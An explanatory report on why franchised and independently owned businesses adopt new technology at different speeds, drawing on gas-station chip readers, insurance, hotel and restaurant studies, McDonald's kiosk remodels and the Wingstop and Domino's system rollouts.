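In December 2017, two months after the original deadline, Digital Transactions' *Gas Stations Convert To EMV Chip Card Acceptance From the Inside Out* quoted the head of Conexxus saying that no chain, "big or small", had chip readers working across its pumps. Later surveys measured owners' progress. Conexxus (2020) repeated its survey twice that year, and Digital Transactions' *With the Deadline Having Passed, Less Than Half of Sellers Comply* reports that the payments company ACI Worldwide surveyed sellers with 45,000 stations around the time of the final deadline.

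| Date | Source | Owners with every site converted | Owners with no site converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2019 | Conexxus | 14% | 70% |
| Spring 2020 | Conexxus | 15% | 52% |
| August–September 2020 | Conexxus | 15% | 31% |
| April 2021 | Digital Transactions | 48% | not given |
| April 2022 | NACS | about 75% | not given |

These samples differ, so the jump between 2020 and 2021 is probably exaggerated. Conexxus itself suggests that owners who had finished upgrading may have lost interest in answering. Payment records show a smoother rise. Chips accounted for 10% of Visa's transactions at pumps in February 2020 and nearly 50% by the end of January 2021. Mastercard's share was 75% in December 2021, eight months after the deadline. Busy stations count for more in these figures, so the share of stations with chip readers was probably lower.

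Much of the conversion thus came in the year before the penalty took effect and the months just after. That timing suggests the penalty worked, although the software was also becoming available then. The postponements probably slowed conversion. A sales manager at the pump maker Wayne said in 2017 that smaller independent owners had eased off after the first postponement, and that some were hoping for oil company subsidies, which had not yet come. The networks postponed the penalty twice, so owners who waited for a delay were right both times. Even after the deadline, half of the unconverted sellers in ACI's survey could not say when they would be ready.

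### Too little money or too little equipment

Before 2018, the shortage of working software was enough to keep almost all station owners from converting their pumps. A pump maker announced the first chip payment at an American pump only in mid-2017, a few months before the original deadline. American Banker's *EMV and U.S. gas pumps* reports the company's estimate that 25% to 30% of the market had already bought capable pumps but could not convert until the software was ready.

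Pump software has to work with the station's till, its payment processor and several kinds of card, and the card networks have to certify each combination. Fleet cards, which businesses give their drivers, add to the work because each issuer has its own specifications (U.S. Payments Forum, 2017). In mid-2019, none of the seven oil companies and fuel distributors that answered Conexxus's question had certified outdoor systems from all their suppliers. Of 48 owners who had not finished upgrading, 25 cited missing software and 14 were unsure how to pay for the work.

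The same owners had made far more progress indoors, where 86% had chip readers at every site. Finances alone can't explain that gap, but the two upgrades aren't directly comparable. Indoor readers are a smaller job, and the indoor penalty had been in force for nearly four years, while the outdoor one was still more than a year away.

Technicians were scarce too. One store executive put the number certified for pump work at about 3,000 in 2017, or one for every 50 stations. In April 2021, FUELIowa's *EMA Requests Card Networks to Extend Upcoming EMV Liability Shift Deadline* reported that stations in Arkansas were waiting six to ten weeks for equipment and another two or three for installation. Waits like these could make an owner miss a deadline by a few months, but they do not explain years of delay. Some large owners also got around the shortages early. Speedway, a chain with nearly 3,000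 stations, finished its upgrade more than a year before the October 2020 deadline, according to Soverinsky's *Ready or Not* (2019).

Small owners were more likely than large ones to have finished converting their stores, although they should have been the slowest if their finances had been the main obstacle. In Conexxus's 2019 survey, 7 of the 25 owners with ten or fewer stores had converted all of them, compared with none of the 24 owners with more than 50. The pattern was almost the same in autumn 2020. As with scanners, though, a chain has more sites to equip before it is finished, and chains also had many combinations of equipment to convert. Small owners were also more likely not to have started. In autumn 2020, 9 of the 21 small owners had no chip readers at any pump, compared with 4 of the 18 owners with more than 50 stores.

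One respondent to the autumn survey, with about 10,000 sites, did not expect to finish until 2023. Even this very large company must have been unsure how to pay, because owners who were unsure held 55% of the sites in the sample and could have held at most 47% without it.

Cost does seem to have been decisive for a small group. Three owners in the autumn survey had no outdoor chip readers and had not decided whether to install any. All three had 50 or fewer stores and said the cost was too high. Two also thought the risk did not justify the expense, which is different from being unable to raise the money. An owner with little fraud may be right not to buy, and cheaper credit would not change that.

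The surveys provide the least evidence about the typical station owner. Owners with ten or fewer stores hold 63% of the country's convenience stores but held under 0.5% of the sites in Conexxus's 2019 sample, and only 11 respondents had a single store. Owners who answer a trade survey are also likely to be better informed than those who don't. The evidence supports missing software as the main cause of delay up to about 2019 for both large and small owners. For the quarter of retailers still unconverted in 2022, a year after the penalty began, cost and low expected losses are more plausible explanations, but these surveys don't measure how much each contributed.

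## Insurers, hotels and restaurants: studies that compare forms of ownership

The records on scanners and chip readers mostly compare large owners with small ones. American insurance makes it easier to isolate the effect of ownership, because some insurers own the business that sells their policies and others rely on separate owners.

### Two ways to sell a policy

An insurer can sell through its own employees, directly to customers by phone, post or website, or through independent agents, who run their own businesses and offer policies from several insurers. The *Barrese Nelson Synopsis*, a short summary of research on insurance sales, explains that independent agents appeal to insurers because the insurer pays no salary or office costs and owes a commission only when the agent sells a policy. In property insurance, the agent usually owns the client list, so the insurer cannot freely approach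 those customers itself.

Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it owns two successive stages of a business, here writing policies and selling them. An independent agent resembles a franchisee, except that the agent can offer the same customer a rival's product, which a franchise contract normally forbids.

Forman and Gron (2011), in *Vertical Integration and Information Technology Investment in the Insurance Industry*, compared how quickly more than 100 insurers adopted internet tools. They presented an earlier version, *Vertical Integration and Information Technology Adoption*, at a conference in 2005, so the tools date from the early years of the commercial web. Vertically integrated insurers were significantly faster to adopt consumer internet applications that complemented their existing way of selling. Integration made no difference to the adoption of tools for electronic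 communication between an insurer and its sales force, or of basic internet access and other technologies not used in selling.

The abstract of the 2011 paper indicates that ownership affected the adoption of one kind of tool, but it does not give the length of the delay.

### Who ends up with the customer

In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb attribute the result to the risk of opportunism. If an insurer pays for a website that attracts customers and passes them to an independent agent, the agent may sell them a competitor's policy.

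As an invented example, suppose such a website costs $3 million and attracts 10,000 customers, each worth $100 a year to whichever insurer covers them. An insurer with its own sales force gains $1 million a year and recovers the cost in 3.0 years. If independent agents place three customers in ten with rivals, the insurer gains $700,000 a year and recovers the cost in 4.3 years. If the insurer requires projects to recover their cost within 3.5 years, losing more than one customer in seven is enough to stop the project. This problem is harder to solve by bargaining than the one a royalty creates. A franchisor can offset its royalty by sharing the cost of the equipment, but a rival insurer that receives part of the gain has no reason to help pay for the website.

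Tools that connect insurers with agents carry less of this risk. Sending applications electronically saves time for both the agent and the insurer, and the link brings in no new customers for the agent to divert. Such links were familiar before the web. *Determinants of Electronic Integration in the Insurance Industry*, a 1994 study of 120 independent agencies that sold commercial property and casualty insurance, concerns the dedicated computer systems that linked separate firms in the industry.

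Insurers had another reason to hold back from consumer websites. A columnist warned in PropertyCasualty360's *Carrier Web Strategies* (2001) that insurers selling online alongside their agents would lose the agents' trust, and that those that dropped their agents would see premiums fall and claims rise. The warning applies most to websites that compete with agents, whereas Forman and Gron studied applications that complemented the existing sales channel. Still, some of the slower insurers may have been protecting a sales force they depended on.

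Waiting may have done them little harm at first. PropertyCasualty360's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2002) reported that consumers looked at insurance websites but still bought from agents and direct insurers, and that insurers were giving priority to connecting their branches, employees and partners. Fourteen years later, the research firm J.D. Power found that nearly half of customers got a quote from an insurer's website but only 25% bought online, while 50% bought through an agent and 22% by phone, according to Claims Journal's *J.D. Power* (2016). J.D. Power put this down partly to weak websites at insurers that sold through agents, and one of its executives said that heavy digital investment had given direct insurers an advantage. This later difference in website quality may not have the same cause as the earlier difference in timing.

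### Firms choose their form of ownership

A gap in adoption between integrated firms and others may have nothing to do with integration. In a hypothetical chain, every outlet in a busy location installs a machine after two years and every outlet in a quiet location after six, regardless of who owns it. If 80% of the company-run outlets are in busy locations and only 30% of the franchised ones are, the average lag is 2.8 years for the company-run outlets and 4.8 years for the franchised ones. Anyone comparing the averages would find a two-year difference caused entirely by location.

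A study that compares firms with different structures at one point in time can't rule out an unobserved factor that explains both a firm's structure and its results. Beck and Scott Morton (2020) raise this problem in *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers*, their comments on draft US guidelines for mergers between firms at different stages of a supply chain. Of the 31 older studies of vertical integration they reviewed, eight relied on such comparisons. They also describe newer research by Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, who found that American business sites in vertically integrated firms differed from others in productivity, revenue and capital per worker. Firm size accounted for most of the difference. The gap was much smaller, but did not vanish, among firms whose vertical ownership had changed.

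Technology can also affect ownership. Forman and McElheran found that manufacturers that used the internet to coordinate with other firms traded more on the market and made fewer transfers inside the firm. This effect is unlikely to explain the insurance result, because most insurers had chosen how to sell policies long before the web existed.

The tools that showed no ownership effect, basic internet access and links to agents, help test the insurance result. If insurers with independent agents had simply been slow, poor or badly run, they should have been late with these tools too. But a modest difference could go undetected in a sample of a little over 100 firms, and if nearly every insurer got basic access within a year or two, there was hardly any difference to find.

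A more serious objection is that the two groups may have sold different things. Insurers that cover factories or unusual risks often rely on independent agents, and a consumer website is less useful to them than to a company selling standard car policies. That would delay their consumer tools but not their e-mail, which is the pattern Forman and Gron observed. Their detailed data on how each insurer was organized helps account for such differences, but only the ones it recorded. The conflict over customers remains the better explanation, partly because trade writers were describing it at the time.

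### What hotels get for their technology spending

People in the hotel trade often say that franchising slows the adoption of technology. Minogue (2007), in *Bridging the Technology Gap*, wrote that chains without franchisees can install new systems very quickly, while franchisees hesitate to buy expensive equipment that has a short life and returns that are hard to measure. Minogue added that when a franchisor negotiates a bulk discount based on the volume of its own hotels, the vendor has no margin left to pay for explaining the product to franchisees. Minogue was a marketing executive at a supplier and gave no data, so the article is evidence of what the trade believed but not of how large the lag was.

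In *Hotel Operator Types in the Digital Era*, Medeiros, Hua and colleagues (2021) summarize their 2020 study of how much revenue hotels get from each dollar of technology spending. They used records of 2,238 US hotels from 2010 to 2017. The average hotel took in $10.2 million a year and spent $188,168 on information technology, a little under 2% of revenue.

The hotel studies compared independent hotels, franchised hotels and hotels run under a management contract. A franchised hotel gets the chain's reservation system, pricing tools and loyalty scheme. Under a management contract, the owner keeps the building but hires a company to run the hotel, usually for a percentage of gross sales.

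In the 2020 study, franchised hotels and those run by management companies brought in more revenue per technology dollar than independents did. If that reflects a real advantage, franchised hotels have a stronger reason than independents to buy new technology. This is compatible with Minogue's argument, though it might seem to be the reverse, because Minogue compared franchised chains with chains that run their own hotels. The study had no separate category for those chains, so it can't show whether franchising is slower or less effective than single ownership.

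Franchised hotels did better on profit than both independents and hotels run by management companies, although the management-company hotels had matched them on revenue. Medeiros and colleagues note that a management company paid a share of sales tends to favor investments that raise revenue, and a royalty gives a franchisor the same incentive.

Part of the franchised hotels' apparent advantage could come from how technology spending is recorded. Suppose two hotels each take in $10 million a year and use identical systems. The independent spends $200,000 on technology, including $80,000 for a booking system. The franchised hotel pays for the same booking system through its royalty, so it records only $120,000 in technology spending. The independent then takes in $50 per recorded technology dollar and the franchised hotel $83, although neither uses its technology any better. The study's statistical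 tests are more elaborate than this ratio, but they would be skewed in the same way if the technology figure leaves out what the franchisor spends.

Franchised hotels may also have differed from independents to begin with. A brand is more likely to accept a hotel in a good location, where a better booking system can draw on more demand. Causation could also run the other way, since a hotel with rising revenue can afford to spend more on technology. Hotels that change their form of ownership provide better evidence than hotels that never do. Medeiros and colleagues cite earlier research on independents that joined a franchise, which found a slight drop in financial results in the early years and an immediate, sharp drop in service quality. Any advantage of franchising evidently takes time to appear, and a simple comparison of long-franchised hotels with independents misses these early declines.

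There is still good reason to think shared expertise matters. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of electronic medical records in which hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers were more likely to cut their costs. Hospitals without such workers nearby had substantially higher costs even six years after adopting the records. An independent hotel that cannot call on a franchisor's specialists may be in a similar position. The hotels in the 2020 study were fairly large businesses, so the gap could be wider among small motels, where the study did not measure it.

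### Where the chain has no routine

The third comparison, *Chain Affiliation and Human Resource Investments* (published in Organization Science), uses a survey of a random national sample of restaurants to compare how company-run, franchised and independent outlets manage their staff. The researchers expected the chain's influence to dominate where the chain had a well-developed routine to hand down, and the owner's incentives to dominate where it did not. In areas without such a routine, franchisees put more weight on cutting costs and invested less in staff practices than company-run outlets or independents did.

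Independents also invested more than franchisees, although they are usually smaller and have no headquarters to support them. Size and lack of support therefore don't explain the gap, but a shared brand could. Suppose better training costs $10,000 a year and adds $12,000 in profit before that cost, with $8,000 going to the restaurant that pays for it and $4,000 to other outlets of the chain, because satisfied customers visit those too. A company that owns all the outlets gains $2,000, so it pays for the training. A franchisee would lose $2,000, so it doesn't. An independent has no sister outlets, so it keeps everything its reputation earns.

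Franchisees and company managers might also differ for other reasons. Headquarters may keep the restaurants that are busiest or easiest to supervise and franchise the rest, and quieter restaurants have less money to spend on training. A survey of existing restaurants cannot settle this alone, but evidence on hygiene inspections, described by Beck and Scott Morton, helps a little. Jin and Leslie found that company-run restaurants had better hygiene scores than franchised ones, but that the difference disappeared where restaurants had to post their grades for customers to see. Posting a grade does not change a restaurant's location or owner, so much of the gap must have come from franchisees' incentives, an explanation that also fits the staffing survey.

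These studies bear on what happens after a firm buys technology, though they don't measure adoption. Agrawal and colleagues review research showing that firms often wait several years for a return on information technology because they first have to work out new ways of operating. A franchisee who receives an AI scheduling tool without a tested routine for using it may well spend too little on training to profit from it. If headquarters also supplies the routine, the staffing study suggests that who owns the restaurant should matter less.

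In both insurance and restaurants, the effect of ownership depended on the task, which is a reason not to assume the same delay for every technology in a franchised industry. A tool that comes with a complete routine may spread as fast through franchised outlets as through company-run ones. The insurance evidence may apply less directly to franchising, because the insurer was paying and could lose customers to a rival, whereas a franchisee usually pays and cannot sell a rival brand. Measuring the delay in franchising would require installation dates for the same machine in company-run and franchised outlets of one chain, matched by sales and location. Neither the hotel study nor the restaurant survey recorded these dates.

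## McDonald's self-order kiosks, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022 McDonald's put self-order kiosks, touch screens where customers choose and pay for their food, into most of its US restaurants. Franchisees owned about 95% of those restaurants. McDonald's totals combine franchised and company-run restaurants, so they don't allow a matched comparison of the two, which the hotel and restaurant studies also lack. But the actual pace can be compared with the planned one, because McDonald's set a deadline and then extended it by two years after its franchisees rebelled.

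### A remodel that included kiosks

McDonald's called the program "Experience of the Future". A converted restaurant got kiosks, digital menu boards, table service and parking spots for customers who ordered on a phone app. It also got larger coffee counters, according to Convenience Store News' *McDonald's & Franchisees Investing $6B to Modernize Most U.S. Restaurants by 2020*. *Tension escalates between McDonald's and franchisees over remodels* (Luna, 2019) also lists new furniture, better drive-thrus and a pick-up counter for delivery orders. Some franchisees had to demolish an aging building and rebuild.

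Kiosks were often a small part of the cost of converting a restaurant. In November 2016 McDonald's executives said that installing them cost $50,000 to $60,000 per restaurant, according to Fortune's *McDonald's Is Rolling Out Table Service Across the U.S* (2016). In May 2017 Business Insider reported that the whole conversion would cost between $150,000 and $700,000, so kiosks made up between about 7% and 40% of the total. McDonald's wanted to make all the changes together, which tied a fairly cheap technology to an expensive building project. In McDonald's *MCD Q2 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), its executives called Poland the program's "incubator market" and said a visit there had shown them how much difference it made to introduce all the elements at once.

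In late 2016, when about 500 US restaurants had converted, McDonald's would not say how long the rest would take. In March 2017, it said it expected about 2,500 to be converted by the end of that year and intended to finish most of its free-standing US restaurants by the end of 2020 (McDonald's, 2017). McDonald's had about 14,000 US restaurants in all.

### Who paid

McDonald's offered to pay 55% of the cost of remodeling. Business Insider described the commitment as the first of its kind, because franchisees normally had to pay for upgrades themselves. McDonald's and its franchisees together planned to spend $6 billion, according to Convenience Store News, which comes to about $430,000 for each of 14,000 restaurants. The true average may have been higher, because McDonald's budgeted nearly $1 billion in its 2018 annual report for about 2,000 conversions the following year. That is almost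 $500,000 each from the company alone, more than 55% of even the most expensive remodel, so either costs had risen or the budget covered other building work.

Was 55% enough to make up for the royalty? US franchisees paid McDonald's about 14% of their sales in royalties and rent in 2018 ($5.0 billion on sales of $35.9 billion). The average US restaurant sold $2.9 million a year, according to the company's *McDonald's Fact Sheet* (2020). McDonald's said that converted restaurants around the world had beaten their markets by a mid-single-digit percentage. A 5% rise in sales would bring in another $145,000 a year. If 40% of that remained after food and other variable costs, as in the earlier invented example, the franchisee would keep $37,700 and headquarters would collect $20,300.

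| Cost of the conversion | Franchisee's payback if McDonald's pays 55% | Franchisee's payback if McDonald's pays 40% | Single owner's payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.6 years |
| $430,000 | 5.1 years | 6.8 years | 7.4 years |
| $700,000 | 8.4 years | 11.1 years | 12.1 years |

In every row, the franchisee recovers the money sooner than a single owner would. When all the gain comes from added sales, the contribution needed to offset the royalty is the royalty rate divided by the margin, here 14/40, or 35%. A 55% contribution would be too small only if the margin fell below about 25%. On these figures, the royalty does not explain why franchisees objected.

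McDonald's headquarters would need almost 12 years to recover 55% of the cost of an average conversion through royalties and rent alone. But it owned or leased the buildings, so it was also improving its own property. According to its 2018 report, depreciation on its investments in the program had cut the profit margin on its US franchised restaurants.

### What happened to sales and labor

The payback periods depend heavily on the 5% sales gain. If sales rose by only 2%, the franchisee would wait 12.8 years to recover its share of the cost of an average conversion, and a single owner would wait 18.5 years.

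McDonald's had some evidence for its forecast. One British executive reported an 8% sales increase in central London, according to Fortune. In November 2018 the company told investors that US conversions were bringing "the sales lifts we expected", according to Nation's Restaurant News. Customers in France, Italy and Spain placed well over half of their in-restaurant orders at kiosks in 2018, but this does not show that sales rose, because they might have bought the same meals at the counter.

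National figures are also inconclusive. McDonald's reported that sales at US restaurants open for at least 13 months rose 2.5% in 2018 and 5.0% in 2019, while customer visits fell 2.2% and 1.9%. It attributed the 2018 sales growth to higher prices and changes in what customers bought. The plan had promised more frequent visits as well as bigger orders.

Construction also reduced sales. According to NACS's *McDonald's Slows Restaurant Revamp Schedule* (2018), the finance chief, Kevin Ozan, said restaurants had been out of operation longer than expected and that the recovery had been "a little inconsistent". An analyst at the investment bank RBC estimated that the conversions had taken more than one percentage point off sales in the first three quarters of 2018, according to Business Insider's *RBC*. If that means US sales, the loss was about $290 million. That is about $80,000 for each of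 the roughly 3,500 restaurants converted in those months, more than half of the extra sales that a 5% gain would bring in a year.

The kiosks did not save labor, at least at first. The chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had said they would not reduce staff, because order-takers would move to helping customers use the screens and bringing food to tables. The profit margin at the US restaurants McDonald's owns fell from 16.0% of sales in 2017 to 14.9% in 2018. The company blamed lower labor productivity and higher depreciation from the program, along with higher wages and food costs. These restaurants pay no royalty, so a split incentive between franchisor and franchisee cannot explain the decline.

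A franchisee bears any added labor cost alone, because headquarters takes its share from sales. If a converted restaurant needs $20,000 more labor a year, the franchisee's payback period on an average conversion rises from 5.1 years to 10.9, while headquarters still collects its $20,300. The two could therefore agree about the sales gain and still disagree about whether the conversion was worthwhile.

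### The revolt

On October 10, 2018, more than 400 McDonald's franchisees met in Tampa, Florida, and agreed to form the National Owners Association, the chain's first independent franchisee association. The attendees made up nearly a quarter of its US franchisees, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *McDonald's Franchisees Ponder Independence*. Until then, franchisees had dealt with the company through councils inside its own structure. The new group incorporated as a non-profit in late November, according to Bloomberg Law's *McDonald's Franchisees See Strength in Numbers; Some See a Union* (2018), and more than 1,200 people came to its second meeting in December.

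Franchisees had grievances besides the remodels. *McDonald's operators move to form franchisee association* (Luna, 2018) quotes the organizer, Blake Casper, whose family ran more than 50 restaurants, complaining that control had moved "from local to national". It also quotes an analyst who thought heavy discounting was the main dispute. RBC's analyst also listed disappointing sales of fresh-beef burgers, a shift of marketing money from regions to national campaigns, and a cut in regional offices from 22 to 10. QSR, a trade magazine, reported that one franchisee was taking on debt to meet the remodeling requirements. It also quoted a franchisee who expected the changes to produce a "quantum leap over our competitors".

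On November 27, seven weeks after Tampa, McDonald's changed the terms. It would still pay 55% for work finished by the end of 2020, but franchisees could now wait until 2021 or 2022 if they accepted 40%. The company said the change would give owners more flexibility. An analyst at the brokerage BTIG and another at Bloomberg Intelligence attributed it to the franchisees' complaints, and the timing supports that explanation.

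A franchisee who finished a $430,000 conversion by 2020 would pay $193,500, while one who took the longer deadline would pay $258,000. Paying a third more to wait two years is like borrowing at more than 15% a year. An owner who expected the 5% sales gain would also expect to lose about $75,000 of profit over those two years. Yet many chose to wait, according to sources quoted in Restaurant Business' *McDonald's operators call for halt to new remodels*, partly because they hoped McDonald's would change the design or drop some requirements. Some may also have been short of cash or doubtful about the gain. Fuel station owners who held off on chip readers had similarly hoped that the rules would change.

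In January 2019 the association told members to "stop everything that is not currently in the works" until an internal franchisee council had renegotiated the program. It objected mainly to a wall that hid the kitchen from customers. Most of the roughly 180 owners it surveyed said the wall brought no return and did not improve operations. In a memo quoted by Luna, the association said its members were willing to invest in drive-thrus and kitchens instead. The protest did not target kiosks, but franchisees who stopped a remodel over the wall also stopped their kiosk installations.

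In a November survey by the internal council, seven in ten franchisees were "very unsatisfied" with their cash flow. The association argued that if the projects missed their sales forecasts, 40% of franchisees would fail McDonald's test for renewing their leases. McDonald's disputed the 40% figure and said its franchisees were financially strong. In January 2018, its executives had described franchisee cash flow as close to a record, according to Restaurant Dive. Both sides could be partly right, because a restaurant can earn a good profit in a year when its owner also has to come up with $200,000 or more for construction.

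Franchisees were still in dispute with McDonald's in November 2019, when the company promoted Chris Kempczinski to chief executive. He had run the US business and helped design the remodeling plan. Kowitt (2019), in *New McDonald's CEO Faces Resistance from Franchisees*, reported that unrest among franchisees had been rising and that some thought Kempczinski too inexperienced for the job. Reggie Webb, a Los Angeles franchisee and association member, was more positive. He said that the association had helped make headquarters listen and that sales and cash flow were growing.

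### How fast the conversions went

The totals come from Fortune, QSR, Luna and McDonald's itself. The figure for 2017 is the company's target for the end of that year.

| Date | Converted US restaurants | Share of US restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | about 500 | 4% |
| End of 2017 | about 2,500 | 18% |
| Mid-2018 | more than 5,000 | over a third |
| End of 2018 | about 7,000 | half |
| End of 2019 | about 9,000 | about 70%, by McDonald's count |
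| September 2020 | not given | about 80% of planned conversions |

The 2,000 conversions in 2019 and the 7,000 before them total 9,000, or 65% of all McDonald's restaurants in the US. The company's figure of 70% probably leaves out some sites it never meant to convert.

The first half of the rollout went quickly. McDonald's converted about 4,500 restaurants in 2018, more than its target of 4,000, with franchisees paying close to half the cost. Kroger, which owned its supermarkets, had taken ten years to put scanners in about half of them, though early scanners were a much less mature product than the kiosks.

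The pace of conversions then fell by more than half. Three months after letting franchisees wait until 2022, McDonald's still wrote in its 2018 annual report that it expected to convert nearly all its US restaurants by the end of 2020. It budgeted for only 2,000 conversions in 2019, which would have left almost 5,000 for 2020, more than it had ever completed in a year.

On its January 2022 earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2021, McDonald's told investors that most of its US capital spending in 2022 would go to existing restaurants, including the "completion of our restaurant modernization efforts". A year later, Kempczinski described the previous eight years in the United States as largely a remodeling program and turned to opening new restaurants (Kelso, 2023, *McDonald's sharpens its operations as it returns to domestic unit growth*). Neither statement included a final percentage,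 but the work was evidently nearly finished by the end of 2022.

### Countries that went first

McDonald's had already modernized restaurants in Britain, Australia and Canada when only 500 US restaurants had made the change. By the end of 2019 it said the work was substantially complete in most of its major markets, while the United States was at 70%.

McDonald's also relied on franchisees in those countries. At the end of 2019, they ran 94% of its restaurants in Germany, 92% in Canada, 90% in Britain, 86% in Australia and 85% in France, compared with 95% in the United States. Such small differences cannot explain why the United States started and finished later. The comparison is less useful for judging whether franchising slowed the rollout in all of these countries, because McDonald's had no large market where it owned nearly all the restaurants.

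The difference in drive-thrus probably mattered. About 95% of US restaurants had one, compared with about 70% in France and Germany and 60% in Britain. Kiosks serve people who come inside, so they were probably worth less to a typical US restaurant, whoever owned it. This also fits with American franchisees wanting to spend the money on drive-thrus instead. Scale may have mattered too, since the US program covered 13,846 restaurants, more than the 10,465 in all of the company's other directly managed markets combined.

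### How much of the delay came from ownership

McDonald's extended the deadline by two years, but most restaurants were less than two years late. In June 2018 it planned to convert 1,000 restaurants a quarter. At that pace it would have reached 80% of the chain around the start of 2020, but it got there by September 2020, about nine months later. The first half of the restaurants were on time. If the last ones finished at the end of 2022, two years after the original deadline, and the pace was steady between these points, the average restaurant was about five months late.

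Only part of those five months was due to franchising. Construction was already closing restaurants for longer than planned, and profit margins in company-run restaurants were falling. A single owner might well have slowed down too after seeing those results. But the sharp drop in conversions after November 2018 is hard to explain without the franchisees, because McDonald's had just beaten its target and had told investors that sales were rising as it expected.

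The pandemic explains little of the first delay. In its annual report for 2019, published in early 2020, McDonald's planned to convert 1,800 more US restaurants in 2020. That would have brought the total to about 83%, so the company had already accepted that roughly one restaurant in six would miss the original date. Progress to September 2020 was close to that plan. The pandemic may have done more to delay the last fifth of conversions, because customers used drive-thrus more and kiosks became less urgent, but the owners who had accepted 40% already had until 2022. A lack of money is a less likely reason for the late finish, since McDonald's reported record franchisee cash flow in 2021, up by about $125,000 per restaurant.

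Franchisee ownership may also have caused delay before 2017, which the five months do not include. In 2016, only about half of McDonald's US restaurants had been renovated recently, according to analysts cited by Fortune, and some franchisees were already resisting large investments. McDonald's then had to offer to pay 55% of the cost. Headquarters might have started sooner if it had owned the restaurants, although it would also have had to pay the full cost.

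In 2019 McDonald's bought Dynamic Yield, whose software decides what to offer each customer. By the end of that year it was running the software on digital menu boards at more than 11,000 US drive-thrus, while it converted about 2,000 restaurants for kiosks during the year. Adding software to an existing screen does not require closing the restaurant or hiring builders. McDonald's also reported that the software raised the average order size, so franchisees could see a return quickly. The owners were the same in both cases, which suggests that divided ownership slows a technology much more when adopting it is expensive and requires construction.

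## Domino's and Wingstop: franchised chains that installed new systems quickly

In 2025 Wingstop, a chicken-wing chain whose franchisees own almost all of its US restaurants, installed a new computer system in all its US kitchens in under ten months. Domino's, the pizza chain, required franchisees to use its own store system, and a federal appeals court upheld its right to do so. Franchisees own 6,751 of Domino's 7,043 US stores, according to SharpSheets' *Domino's Franchise FDD, Profits & Costs (2025)*.

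Valo and colleagues argue that franchises are especially well suited to adopting new technology because their outlets have to be consistent. Wingstop supports that view better than Domino's, which installed its system in the first company-run stores seven years before its franchisees' deadline and went through a lawsuit in between.

### Wingstop's kitchen screens

Wingstop's cooks used to work from paper tickets, which sometimes fell behind the counter. Restaurant Business' *How Wingstop's Smart Kitchen upgrades will change the game* describes their replacement, the Smart Kitchen. A machine-learning model forecasts how much food each restaurant will need in every 15-minute period, using data such as the weather, local sports events and school hours. When an order arrives, a screen at the fryer station shows how many pieces of each kind of chicken to cook. A worker swipes the order away when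 it is done, and it appears on the next station's screen.

The system needs four touch screens and runs on a restaurant's existing servers, so installers can put it in overnight, according to Restaurant Dive. Staff can learn it in one shift but take about four weeks to reach the new speed.

Wingstop first tested the system in about 30 restaurants. It had reached more than 400 by the spring of 2025 and 1,000 by the middle of the year, and that autumn Wingstop told investors it was in more than 2,000. By the end of December every US restaurant had it. Company-run restaurants got it first, at least a year before the last franchisees. That lag came from Wingstop's testing schedule and gave franchisees results from restaurants where headquarters had risked its own money.

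Franchisees were apparently keen. Marisa Carona, the executive in charge of US franchise operations, said some called every day asking to move up the installation list. Carona had an interest in saying so, but the chain finished installing the system in ten months, which would have been difficult if many owners had been reluctant.

### What the kitchens cost and what changed

Wingstop did not disclose the price. The trade site 1851 Franchise lists $28,000 to $40,000 for the tills, software and related hardware in a new Wingstop, and another trade site, Franchise Direct, shows that this includes the kitchen display. A restaurant that already had tills and servers probably paid less than $40,000, unless wiring or subscription fees were large. Entrepreneur reports that a Wingstop costs about $500,000 to open and that many franchisees recover the money by the end of the second year. Such an outlet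 earns about $250,000 a year, so $40,000 is about two months' earnings.

Wingstop's chief executive, Michael Skipworth, said orders that had taken 18 to 22 minutes took about 10 in restaurants that had adjusted to the system. Some of the improvement may have come from Wingstop's switching from hand-cut to frozen fries during the same rollout, removing a kitchen job. Delivery times fell by only about 15%, and Barchart reports that about half of the restaurants were meeting the 10-minute target once all of them had the system.

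The effect on sales is harder to judge. In mid-2025 Skipworth said that restaurants with the system had "meaningfully higher" sales growth than a control group, but he didn't give figures. In the last quarter of 2025, sales at established US restaurants were 5.8% lower than a year earlier, and Restaurant Business' *Wingstop reports first full-year drop in same-store sales in 22 years* reports a 3.3% fall for the whole year. Sales at company-run restaurants, which had used the system longest, grew by 1.6% in that last quarter. In AlphaStreet's *Wingstop Inc Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the finance chief, Alex Kaleida, credited this partly to the system and partly to a more varied mix of customers in Dallas, where those restaurants are, so the 7.4-point gap between them and established US restaurants overall overstates the system's effect.

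Sales had not recovered by autumn 2026. secwatch.observer's *Wingstop Q3 same-store sales fell 5.4%* (2026) also gives average yearly sales of $1.85 million per US restaurant, down from $2.0 million at the end of 2025. Most restaurants had the system a year earlier, so the 5.4% decline is weak evidence of its effect, and sales might have fallen further without it. Still, franchisees who bought it expecting growth have not yet seen any, and nearly all of them installed it before anyone could know whether growth would follow.

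### How Domino's made Pulse compulsory

Domino's developed Pulse, its in-house ordering and sales system, in the 1990s and began installing it in company-run stores in 2001. It later told every franchisee to buy and install Pulse by June 30, 2008. Franchisees could buy the hardware only from IBM and the software only from Domino's.

A group of franchisees in Minnesota, Maine, Missouri and Ohio refused. They argued that Domino's only wanted the extra revenue, and they sued. The dispute depended on one clause of the standard contract, quoted in the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Bores v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2008). Under that clause, Domino's will provide specifications for equipment, including computer hardware and software, and franchisees "may purchase items meeting our specifications from any source."

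The trial court sided with the franchisees in 2007. It read "specifications" as a description detailed enough for someone else to build a comparable system, because "any source" would mean little if there were only one seller. Domino's said it would give specifications to franchisees who asked. Nation's Restaurant News reported that the company would also rewrite all future contracts, including renewals, to require franchisees to buy from Domino's or a source it approved.

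On June 20, 2008, ten days before the deadline, the appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that a buyer can specify a car by listing its features or by naming a make and model, so Domino's could specify Pulse by name. The court read "any source" to mean any existing source, even if there was only one. A franchisee could also still buy a used Pulse system from another franchisee. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, notes that Domino's therefore did not have to reveal how its software worked.

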